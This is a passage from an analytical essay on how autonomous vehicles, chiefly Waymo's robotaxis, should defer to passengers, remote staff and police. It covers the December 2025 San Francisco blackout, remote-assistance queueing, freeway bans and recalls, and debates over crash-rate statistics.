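Drivers may object that a speed limiter takes away their freedom, as a Canadian truck driver argued in court. Nyholm and Smids reply that nobody has a legal or moral right to drive dangerously, so a limiter removes only the physical ability to do so. Drivers may also object that human dignity includes choosing to obey the law. Nyholm and Smids answer that drivers could still choose to follow plenty of other rules, and that being protected from others' recklessness is also part of a dignified life. They argue that if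 automated cars prove much safer, people who keep driving themselves should take extra precautions.

The argument about freedom is convincing for speeding but leaves much of the coordination problem unsolved. A speed limiter does not stop a driver from cutting in front of a robotaxi or refusing to let it merge. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) finds that every strategy proposed so far harms some human value, such as safety, democracy or accountability. Yet leaving automated and human driving styles inconsistent could even increase crashes during the transition, according to simulations described in *ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International*.

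Nyholm and Smids write about drivers, and their third option is harder to defend for pedestrians. The nearest equivalent to a speed limiter for people on foot is a jaywalking law that bans crossing except at marked places, which Britain has never had. At least in 2018, the law commissions thought that automated vehicles' inability to cope with pedestrians did not justify restricting pedestrians' freedom, though they would reconsider if the overall benefits proved large enough. Drivers who accept a speed limiter give up a habit that endangers others, whereas pedestrians who may no longer cross an empty street give up something harmless so that cars can keep moving.

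## Obeying passengers, remote staff and police

Deferring goes further than yielding, because the car lets someone else decide what it does. This may be someone in the car who takes over the driving, a remote worker who confirms what the software proposes, or a police officer who directs traffic. Deferring makes the car safer only if this person has information that the software lacks and can supply it before the car has to act.

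| Who decides | What they may know that the software does not | How fast they can answer | Who should answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in the car | What an odd scene means, or that the sensors have missed something | Several seconds if they were not watching the road | That person, if they had time to understand the situation; otherwise the company |
| Remote staff | What an odd scene means, and what is happening to the rest of the fleet | Seconds on a normal day, minutes when many cars ask at once | The company, which employs the staff and runs the software |
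| Police officer or firefighter | Why the usual rules do not apply, such as a fire around the corner | At once, if the software recognises the signal | The official for the order, the company for carrying it out safely |

Laws on liability differ from place to place, so the last column gives only what seems fair.

### The big red button

Asimov's laws, as adapted for vehicles, rank obedience below human safety, so a car would refuse an order that endangered somebody. Gerdes and Thornton point out that real automated vehicles have put obedience first. Every one they knew of had an emergency switch, the "big red button", that gave control back to the driver on demand, even if the software predicted that the driver would cause a crash. Gerdes and Thornton ask whether a car that expects a collision should hand over control at all. They leave the question open, but note that airliner designers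 have tried both approaches.

The best reason for giving the person the last word is that software cannot check for its own blind spots. If the sensors have missed a pedestrian, the software predicts no collision and would classify a sudden order to swerve as dangerous, so a car programmed to reject dangerous orders would not swerve. People are also better at interpreting what they see. The car's sensors cover every direction and work better in the dark, but a passenger may realise that what looks like a shallow puddle is a flooded underpass.

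The main argument against the button is that a passenger may take too long to take over. Suppose a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour predicts a collision in two seconds. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops in 1.7 seconds. A passenger who has been reading may need several seconds just to understand the scene, a delay that American road designers allow for. Handing over in the last two seconds would give control to somebody who cannot stop in time, when the car still could, and would let the company blame that person for the crash.

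Even people paid to watch the road can fail to do it. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Crash investigators found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before impact. The employee in the driver's seat had been looking at a phone, and looked up about one second before the car hit her. One crash cannot show how often operators fail to watch, but a robotaxi passenger has less reason to watch than a paid operator. Soni and Fox's operator did stop the vehicle in time, but that vehicle was moving far more slowly than a car in traffic.

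The two arguments apply to different situations. An override helps when an attentive person notices something the software has missed. It hardly helps as a response to the software's alarm, because by then the car can brake sooner than a person can react. A private car with a driver in the seat can therefore keep the button, but its software should continue braking until the driver has taken over.

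Gerdes and Thornton expect the answer to depend on whether society comes to see these machines as more capable cars or as robots with responsibilities of their own. In a robotaxi, who is on board matters more. The passenger may be drunk, asleep or unable to drive, and has not agreed to drive just by ordering a taxi. It is reasonable to let the passenger end the trip, and the European rules already require a way to request a stop. The software should still choose where to stop, because stopping immediately would be dangerous on a freeway or a railway crossing.

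### What remote staff can add

Remote assistance leaves the driving to the software. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gives the example of a traffic light that has lost power. The company's cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, as the traffic code requires of human drivers, but a car may first request confirmation from staff that it should go.

A person can sometimes correct the software, for example when the traffic light is working but hidden by glare, or when an officer is directing traffic from an unexpected spot. Remote staff can also know things that no single car can detect, such as a power cut across the whole district. But they depend on what the car sends them, and they see the junction later than the car's sensors do.

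The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith raises the possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car may reject everything its remote staff suggest. That can be a useful protection, because a tired worker who approves a path through a crosswalk should not be able to override the fixed limit on hitting pedestrians. But the same limit can leave a car stopped in a junction after a person has correctly told it that the way is clear.

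### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo (2026) and the city's transportation agency, SFMTA, described what followed in filings to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. SFMTA filed its *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency departments as well.

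| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark. Waymo reports no notable trouble in the early hours. |
| 2:20 pm | The first fire crew to reach the substation finds a Waymo blocking traffic and has to move it. |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual number, and replies slow down. |
| 5:14 pm | The city sends out an ambulance. A stalled Waymo blocks its route, and it arrives 40 minutes late. |
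| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers report a Waymo blocking a fire engine's route to a burning building. Ten minutes later they are still on hold. |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and speeds up the return of its cars to their depots. |
| 6:00–8:00 pm | The city receives more reports of problems than at any other time that day. |

Waymo's cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, most of them without trouble. But cars that had asked for confirmation waited until somebody replied, some of them in junctions. Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which a car could not proceed without outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Staff had to fetch the car in the remaining cases, which SFMTA puts at up to 64.

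The count of 1,593 includes cars held up by ordinary congestion, so it overstates the trouble in that respect. Waymo treats the durations and locations of the stops as confidential, and SFMTA could not obtain them, so nobody outside the company and its regulator can tell how long a typical stop lasted.

San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight on the day of the power cut, against six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them a stalled Waymo blocked public transport, in one case for 41 minutes. The city thinks the true numbers are higher, because its staff were busy with the emergency. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, while the city had records of at least four. At a hearing three weeks after the power cut, the company conceded only a "small number of instances" in which its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles,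 according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

The telephone line for emergency crews failed in the same way as the line between the cars and their remote staff. Dispatchers called it 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called five times without getting an effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

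Soon after the event, Bryant Walker Smith suggested that the cars might have lost contact with their staff or rejected the staff's suggestions, or that the company might have mismanaged the queue of requests. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut did knock out some mobile networks. Waymo's account supports the third explanation, at least for the hours after 5 pm. Philip Koopman also told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". The surge in requests does not explain the car that firefighters found at 2:20 pm, since Waymo dates the surge to the late afternoon.

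### How a queue of questions grows

A fleet's cars can ask more questions than its staff can answer. In a hypothetical fleet of 500 cars, if each car asks one question every ten minutes and each reply takes 30 seconds, answering them all requires 25 staff, so 20 staff would fall behind.

1. The cars send 500 / 10 = 50 questions a minute.
2. Each member of staff answers two a minute, so together they answer 40.
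3. The backlog therefore grows by 10 a minute.

The queue soon grows more slowly, because a car that is waiting for an answer sends no new questions. It stops growing when 100 cars are standing still, because the 400 still driving send 40 questions a minute, which is exactly what the staff can handle. By then, each answer takes two and a half minutes instead of 30 seconds. The queue reaches more than four-fifths of its final length within 20 minutes.

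| Change to the example | Cars standing still at any moment | Time per question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.5 minutes |
| Each car asks every 5 minutes | 300 | 7.5 minutes |
| Each reply takes 1 minute | 300 | 15 minutes |
| 25 staff instead of 20 | 24 | 30 seconds |
| Each car asks every 20 minutes | 12 | 30 seconds |

These figures are averages, and questions arrive in bunches, so the queues would be somewhat longer, especially with 25 staff, who would have almost no time to spare. Stalled cars can also block other robotaxis, as photographs from San Francisco showed, and the blocked cars may then need help too.

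The table shows why a check that works well for years can fail in an afternoon. On a normal day, cars send questions to remote staff mostly independently of one another, so a company can plan for the average number. A power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same question within minutes. If the company hired enough staff to handle that, most of them would be idle on every other day.

A better remedy is to answer the shared question once for all the affected cars. Waymo said that it had introduced the confirmations early on "out of an abundance of caution" and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. By the end of January it could mark a whole region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and request confirmation less often. It had also set up an alert for sudden jumps in requests about dead signals. Marking a whole region carries a risk, because power cuts are patchy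 and a car set to expect dark signals may more readily mistake a working red light, hidden by glare, for a dead one.

### What officials concluded

Waymo told the commission that the power cut had raised no safety or reliability issue that the current rulemaking needed to address. San Francisco disagreed and asked the state to require emergency plans scaled to fleet size, joint exercises with local agencies, and disclosure of where cars stall and for how long.

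The city's supervisors held a hearing on 2 March 2026. According to a summary by the county transportation authority, SFCTA, Waymo apologised, and both sides agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to remove its cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* reports that the supervisors doubted whether the promised changes would be enough. KQED also reports that after another traffic breakdown on 4 July, San Francisco's mayor wrote to the state to ask for tighter rules.

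Moving a driverless car manually takes firefighters away from their work. They first try hand signals. If the car does not respond, they talk to the company through a speaker on the car's exterior. If the company's staff cannot move the car, they may release control so that a firefighter can drive it away. Waymo says it has trained more than 25,000 emergency workers to deal with its cars. The training is useful, but it leaves public employees doing part of the company's job, which Bryant Walker Smith describes as a subsidy.

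### Driving around the police

Eleven months after the power cut, Waymo's cars were in trouble for the opposite reason. On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol stopped traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris. It used a traffic break, in which patrol cars with flashing lights slow down across all the lanes and hold everyone behind them. Drivers have no signs or markings to follow, and Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused the first time but staying behind the police anyway.

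A Waymo at the front of the queue tried to pass the police cars. It edged towards a gap, hesitated, and briefly drove onto the shoulder before officers swerved across to block it. It then returned to its place in the queue. According to Potter, in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, the Highway Patrol had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. The officers could give orders only by moving their cars, and the software had to recognise those movements as orders.

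The day before, three Waymos had driven into a closed construction zone on Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses autonomous vehicles, barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. The ban covers testing as well as passenger service (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the cars posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering zones where people were working (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). The construction zones were the main reason for the order, though the traffic break contributed. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

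Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide, which affected five of its operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

The construction-zone problem was several months old. Waymo cars had driven into such zones on 18 May, and the DMV had already imposed restrictions once. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, says that a car might enter a zone at speed because it failed to recognise the zone, or because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

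The second cause is a fault in the decision rule. A closed lane is usually the emptiest lane on the road. A planner that penalises driving near other vehicles more than passing a row of cones may pick the closed lane as the safest way around a hazard, although people on foot may be working a few hundred metres further on. The cones mark a danger that drivers cannot yet see. The planner would account for that danger if it treated the cones as a fixed limit, which the car may cross only to avoid an immediate collision.

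### An order that lasts longer than the signal

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, which show two ways of failing to defer. Each covers all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

One Waymo recall concerns closed freeway lanes. The recall documents list eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which led to a collision or an injury. Waymo is still working on a repair and is keeping its cars off freeways for now.

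The other concerns junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand. The cars recognised and obeyed a signal to stop, but did not always stay stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall came after a collision in which a Waymo had been following an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

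A planner that replans from scratch several times a second is prone to losing an officer's order. Suppose an officer holds up a hand while the traffic light is green, and a bus then passes between the officer and the car. For the next few seconds the sensors detect a green light and no officer. A human driver would assume that the officer is still standing behind the bus, but the software will drive into the junction unless it has stored the order.

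If the car stored the order forever, it could stay stopped after an officer left without waving it on. It needs some evidence that the order has ended, such as a wave, a clear view showing that the officer has gone, or other traffic moving off with the lights. If it has no such evidence after about half a minute, it should ask remote staff whether the order still applies.

Waymo's cars have made a similar mistake with school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a bus with flashing red lights and then drove on before the lights went off. It also says Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, which may have worked against the duty to wait. Claims Journal reports that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the recall repair.

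A single setting for boldness would not fix both of Waymo's errors, because changing it to correct one would make the other worse. In San Francisco in December, the cars waited for permission to do something that the traffic code already allowed and that they had done thousands of times that day. On Interstate 280 in November, a car tried to pass people who had the authority to stop it and who knew about debris that it could not detect.

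### Orders to stop and orders to go

Hogan asks what a car should do if the person waving it through a red light is not a police officer, or if an officer sends it onto a road where it is not allowed to drive. Software cannot check a badge, and impostors could exploit a car that obeyed everyone.

A car that wrongly obeys an order to stop usually just loses some time, but one that wrongly obeys an order to go may enter a junction in front of a truck. A car can therefore stop for almost anyone who signals it to, including a construction worker or a bystander at a crash, but it should require better evidence of authority before it obeys an order to break a traffic rule. Such an order exempts the car only from the traffic rule, so it must still check for crossing traffic and people in its path, as a human driver would.

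Under this policy, pranksters could stop a car by holding up a hand, much as pedestrians can by stepping into the road. Stopping can also be harmful. A firefighter clearing the way for a fire engine needs the car to move at once, perhaps over a solid line or onto a kerb. To handle this, the software needs to recognise uniforms and emergency vehicles reliably, and the company needs a staffed telephone line.

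An officer may also order something the car cannot do safely, such as turning onto a freeway its permit excludes. The car should then pull over where it blocks nobody and let remote staff talk to the officer.

### When to ask, and what to do while waiting

Whether a car should ask remote staff depends on how much the answer would reduce the risk and how long it would take. Asking is worthwhile if

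(p₁ − p₂) · H > n · t

where p₁ is the chance of a crash if the car relies on its own judgement, p₂ is the chance after a person has checked, H is the harm of a crash expressed in seconds of delay, n is the number of vehicles held up, including the car itself, and t is the wait in seconds.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking with remote staff at a dark traffic signal lowers the chance of a crash from 2 in a million to 1 in a million, and that a crash is as bad as 50 million seconds of delay. The check is then worth up to 50 seconds of delay. On a quiet evening, a reply takes 10 seconds and holds up two vehicles, for a total delay of 20 seconds, so the car should ask. In the overloaded example above, a reply takes 150 seconds. If it holds up ten vehicles, the total delay is 1,500 seconds, and the car should treat the junction as a four-way stop and go when its turn comes. The delay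 is far worse if one of those vehicles is an ambulance.

However, the car should not exceed the designer's risk limit just because the staff are busy, for example by driving onto a flooded road when it cannot tell whether the road is passable. The comparison applies only to choices that are acceptable without help.

Remote staff are well suited to questions that require interpretation and whose answers will still be correct a minute later, such as whether a street is closed for a parade or whether a fallen cable is dangerous. They are of little use for judging a gap in oncoming traffic, which closes before they can reply, or for questions the car can settle with the traffic code and its sensors. The car should obey orders to stop from police, firefighters and road crews before asking any questions, because these people often know of a danger that neither the car nor its staff can detect.

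How a car behaves while it waits for help can matter as much as the answer it gets. Bryant Walker Smith argues that a car should be classed as Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stopping place while it waits. If it pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, Level 3 is arguably more accurate, because the car depends on a person to get it out of trouble.

A car can avoid much of the waiting by sending its request early. If a reply takes 30 seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second that sends its request 300 metres before a junction will get the reply just as it arrives. If no reply has come by then, the car should wait before the junction, never inside it, and pull to the side if the wait grows long. It should still make way for emergency vehicles while it waits.

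The designer also has to decide in advance what the car should do if nobody answers. At a dark signal, it can treat the intersection as a four-way stop. It should stay out of a closed lane, and if an officer has ordered it to stop, it should stay stopped until it has evidence that the order has ended.

The company can stop sending cars into a district as soon as replies slow down, because each additional car adds questions to the queue. On 20 December Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, but many of the cars already on the road still had to drive back through the same dark junctions.

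## What delay costs and what the road record shows

A car that weighs the benefit of checking with remote staff against the delay is comparing crash risk with lost time. Gap thresholds and penalties for crossing a line involve the same comparison, less explicitly. All three rest on the premise that saving time can justify putting somebody at risk, which contradicts the no-risk rule.

### Whose benefit counts

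An autonomous vehicle's usefulness has moral value only because of what its trips achieve. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that around half of Waymo's mileage in California is driven without passengers. If saving passengers' time is what justifies the risk of a left turn, an empty car with nobody waiting behind it should wait for a longer gap in traffic than an occupied one.

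At the official American prices used earlier, saving one minute justifies a 1 in 42 million risk of death, so 42 million one-minute delays, or about 80 years of waiting, weigh as much as one death. One objection is that this total is spread over passengers who each lose only a minute, while the risk can kill a stranger. Applied strictly, this objection would also require a walking-pace speed limit on every street. Hansson's exchange of risks offers a better answer. Saving time can justify a small risk if the people exposed to it save time in the same way on other days, and if the company could not remove the risk cheaply.

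Drivers stuck behind a robotaxi never ordered it, so in one respect they have a stronger claim than its passenger to be spared delay. The company imposes the delay on them, and shortening it only reduces a burden the company created. Delaying an ambulance endangers the patient, so a planner should weigh that delay as a risk to life rather than as an ordinary traveller's lost time.

Access for people who cannot drive is a more important benefit. In its announcements for Houston and Dallas, Waymo quotes the National Federation of the Blind of Texas and the Epilepsy Foundation Texas, which both expect the service to make their members more independent. The foundation calls itself Waymo's partner, but the benefit is real. Drivers already impose risks on others to get around, and it would be unfair to deny the same freedom to people who cannot drive.

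However, access is mainly a reason to have a service at all. A blind passenger gets home whether the car takes a 6-second gap in traffic or waits for one of 8.6 seconds. Access supports bolder driving only where caution keeps passengers from reaching some places. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) describes a San Francisco passenger who until recently would not take a Waymo downtown. One had previously kept her waiting for several minutes behind a double-parked car.

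The company's revenue cannot justify endangering strangers, who have no share in it. Revenue funds the service's other benefits, but those already count, so adding the revenue would count them twice.

Saving lives is the strongest justification for putting lives at risk, because the benefit and the risk are of the same kind. The number saved depends on what the robotaxi trips replace. If robotaxis have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, they reduce total injury crashes only if more than 18 per cent of their miles, including the empty ones, replace miles that people would have driven. Waymo argues that its service could increase crashes only by raising overall driving by more than 80 per cent. That is wrong if the new trips replace bus rides and walks, because every extra mile then adds some risk. Experts quoted by Streetsblog NYC (2026) expect robotaxis in New York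 to draw people away from public transport, which is much safer than cars.

### A duty to use the safer vehicle

If autonomous vehicles endanger others less than human drivers do, people may eventually have a duty to use them. Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, argue for this as follows:

1. If two ways of reaching a goal are equally available, comparably effective and comparably costly, a person must not choose the one that puts others at a significantly higher risk of death or injury.
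2. Driving an ordinary car puts others at significantly higher risk than riding in an autonomous vehicle.
3. An autonomous vehicle serves the purposes of car travel at least as well.
4. Once autonomous vehicles are as easy to obtain and cost about the same, people must therefore stop driving ordinary cars for those purposes.

Bhargava and Berkey defend the first premise with a comparison to drunk driving. It is reasonable to make people accept great inconvenience to avoid killing others, so a drunk person must find another way home. A sober driver who turns down a safer vehicle that is just as convenient has even less of an excuse. They would count an extra risk of 5 or 10 per cent as significant when it affects a large population. They also think the state could then ban the sale of new ordinary cars, for much the same reasons that support compulsory vaccination.

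Misusing a car matters mainly because of the danger. Somebody who steers with their knees on an empty private track misuses the car but wrongs nobody. This weakens the objection that drunk driving is wrong because the driver misuses the car, whereas a sober driver uses it as intended.

A better objection to the second premise is that average crash rates include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a careful driver may be much safer than the average and possibly as safe as the autonomous vehicle. Bhargava and Berkey could answer that most drivers think they are careful, and that a law cannot separate those who are from those who are not. That answer supports a ban more than it supports a duty on each driver.

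Nobody has a duty to choose an autonomous vehicle over driving yet, because Bhargava and Berkey's argument concerns Level 5 vehicles, and none exist. Robotaxis serve a limited number of cities, and Waymo's do not currently use freeways. The third premise also gives a moral reason to avoid overcaution. A robotaxi that takes far longer than an ordinary car is not comparably effective, so nobody has a duty to choose it and people keep driving.

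### Crash rates against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company calculates that they had 82 per cent fewer crashes involving any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95 per cent fewer involving a serious injury or death. It counts crashes regardless of fault.

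Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that NHTSA requires. The crash rate for human drivers comes from police records and mileage figures for the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo raises that rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
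|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles crossing paths at a junction | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |

Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected from human drivers but nearly half of Waymo's. The table does not show which vehicle hit the other from behind.

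*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an outside study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The researchers read the crash reports that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Of 736 crashes, 159 met or might have met that test, including 64 that involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 1.28 per million miles, 68 per cent lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas.

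Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 per cent less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40 per cent less often. The second figure is based on 13 crashes, and its margin of error just includes no difference. If Waymo's cars often braked for no good reason, drivers would probably hit them from behind more often than they hit one another, but the study found no such increase. The improvement is still far smaller than for other crashes, either because caution causes some of these collisions or because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. The data do not show which explanation is right.

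The estimated safety benefit depends a good deal on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo expects human drivers to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27, a rate that covers the whole urban area and is not corrected for unreported crashes. Waymo reports a 90 per cent reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, whereas the figures of Teoh and colleagues imply 76 per cent. Both reductions are large, but a company that wants to look safe has some room to choose a favourable benchmark.

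Waymo employees helped write the peer-reviewed papers behind the company's method. The IIHS study has no Waymo authors but was still a preprint in July 2026. It relies on Waymo's own mileage figures, and Waymo's safety page includes praise from the institute's chief research officer for the company's openness. Other robotaxi companies do not publish their mileage (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026), so no similar comparison exists for them.

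### What critics say about the figures

Several researchers Zipper interviewed are unconvinced. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's transport technology centre, points out that Waymo has driven mostly on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Liu and Koopman both object to pooling results from different versions of the software, because an update could make the cars much safer or much more dangerous. Missy Cummings of George Mason University wants to know how often remote staff step in.

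Empty cars also lower the injury count, and nearly half of the 64 Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that crashes in which an airbag inflates also fell by 82 per cent. Airbags inflate even in empty cars, so empty cars probably explain only part of the improvement.

Fatal crashes are too rare to show yet whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, notes that Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either, while American drivers cover around 80 million miles per death. A fleet exactly as safe as that average would have two or more deaths over the same distance almost half the time. Raifman's comparison is also biased against Waymo, because it counts every fatal crash involving a Waymo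 car, while the national rate counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved. Koopman thinks a clear comparison needs about 2 billion miles.

A Hunter College report put Waymo's rate of deaths and serious injuries at 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire vehicles. Its researchers later retracted the analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to Nessen's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (2026).

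There is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than the average human driver on city streets, but this doesn't show that their caution is the reason. Having no human driver also rules out drunk driving and phone use, and the cars' sensors cover every direction at once. Waymo's comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, so it would not count a collision between two other vehicles caused by a stalled Waymo. It also leaves out delays, such as the time an ambulance loses behind a stalled car.

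### Harm from stopping

In July 2026, NHTSA said it had found a "pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency crews and demanded a solution from the companies (Moon, 2026, *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*). San Francisco's fire chief has complained that Waymos frequently block fire station exits (AI Directory).

Some of the blockages happened during emergencies. In March 2026 a Waymo held up an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin for about two minutes, according to city officials. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Still Has A Problem Stopping For School Buses* (2026) considers the criticism overblown because another ambulance had already stopped just up the road. In Dallas a Waymo blocked emergency crews for more than three minutes after a fatal gas explosion. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion*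 (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, adds that a remote worker prolonged the delay by asking an officer for identification. A company has good reason to check who is ordering a car through a red light, but much less reason to check before moving a car out of a fire engine's way, because an impostor would gain almost nothing from it.

TechCrunch identified at least six emergencies in which police and firefighters had to drive Waymos away, according to The Machine Herald's *Waymo Robotaxis Force First Responders Into Roadside Assistance Role* (2026).

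Other stoppages caused only delays, though long ones. Wilson (2026), in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, describes a woman who sat behind two stationary Waymos through ten green lights and called the police after 50 minutes. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymos got stuck in heavy traffic in San Francisco, and some ran out of power and needed towing (The Machine Record). Sudden stops have also injured test drivers, according to OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026).

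CNN made the widest survey of such cases in 2026. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that CNN found hundreds of incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos, including cars that blocked emergency crews or failed to yield to pedestrians. Waymo told CNN that these incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides.

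Rides are the wrong denominator for blocked ambulances because most trips never come near an emergency. Judging how well the cars behave around ambulances requires knowing how often they meet one and how many seconds each encounter delays the ambulance. Neither Waymo nor NHTSA appears to publish those figures. San Francisco's count of 42 incidents during the December power cut is one of the few official totals, and it covers only one day.

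### Harm from going

Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 to stop its cars from driving past stopped school buses, but CleanTechnica reports that they were still doing so in March 2026. Cummings has suggested that a faulty software update caused the problem. When Zipper asked about this, Waymo said only that it tests every major update rigorously.

Passing a stopped school bus usually injures nobody, so it doesn't appear in crash rates. Cars are required to stop because a child may run out from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see. A car that stops only when it detects a child therefore defeats the rule's purpose. The Texas Tribune (2026) lists Austin's cases among local officials' concerns, along with vehicles that blocked traffic or ignored police officers.

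The National Transportation Safety Board has opened a formal investigation into Waymo, and CBS News links the investigation to school buses and failures to yield. The board is also investigating a crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. In spring 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after several drove into floodwater. One passenger had to climb out through a window.

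A car can also do harm by moving out of the way. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi moved about 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian trapped beneath it. Clearing the lane after a crash is normally considerate, but here the car should have stayed where it was. Cruise paid the victim roughly $10 million, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024.

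### More assertive driving since 2025

Waymo's cars have become noticeably bolder. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make them "confidently assertive" because passive cars disrupt traffic, and that it could not have expanded in San Francisco otherwise. For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. Ludwick defends this by saying that the law against crossing the line conflicts with the law against obstructing traffic.

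Residents have noticed other changes. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he was clear of its front. Another set off from a four-way stop at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn. Some of what looks like confidence may be bad driving, since changing lanes without signalling saves nobody any time, unlike driving around a parked truck, which helps everyone behind it.

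Waymo has published no comparison of its crash rates before and after the change, but its running totals, which pool all software versions, allow a rough check. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports an 80 per cent reduction in injury crashes over nearly 100 million miles to mid-2025. The total reduction had reached 82 per cent by June 2026, so the reduction over the later miles must have been about 83 per cent. These figures give no sign that injury crashes became more common as the cars' driving became bolder. However, Waymo also entered new districts and made many other software changes during that year, any of which could have hidden a small increase. A San Francisco official says the cars now commit more traffic violations.

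The published accounts of a deliberate change are about Waymo. Tesla and Zoox run much smaller services and release too little data for anyone to identify a similar change.

### Whether safety and progress compete

With a given set of sensors and predictions, a designer has to give up some safety to gain progress, because a lower gap threshold means less waiting but a smaller margin for error. Better prediction eases that choice. Suppose a left turn takes 3 seconds, the designer wants 1 second to spare, and the forecast of when the oncoming car will arrive may be wrong by 1.5 seconds. The car then needs a gap of 5.5 seconds. If the error falls to 0.5 seconds, a gap of 4.5 seconds is enough, with the same second to spare. The designer could instead keep the 5.5-second threshold and have 2 seconds to spare. The designer still has to decide how much of the improvement to use for shorter waits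 and how much for a larger margin.

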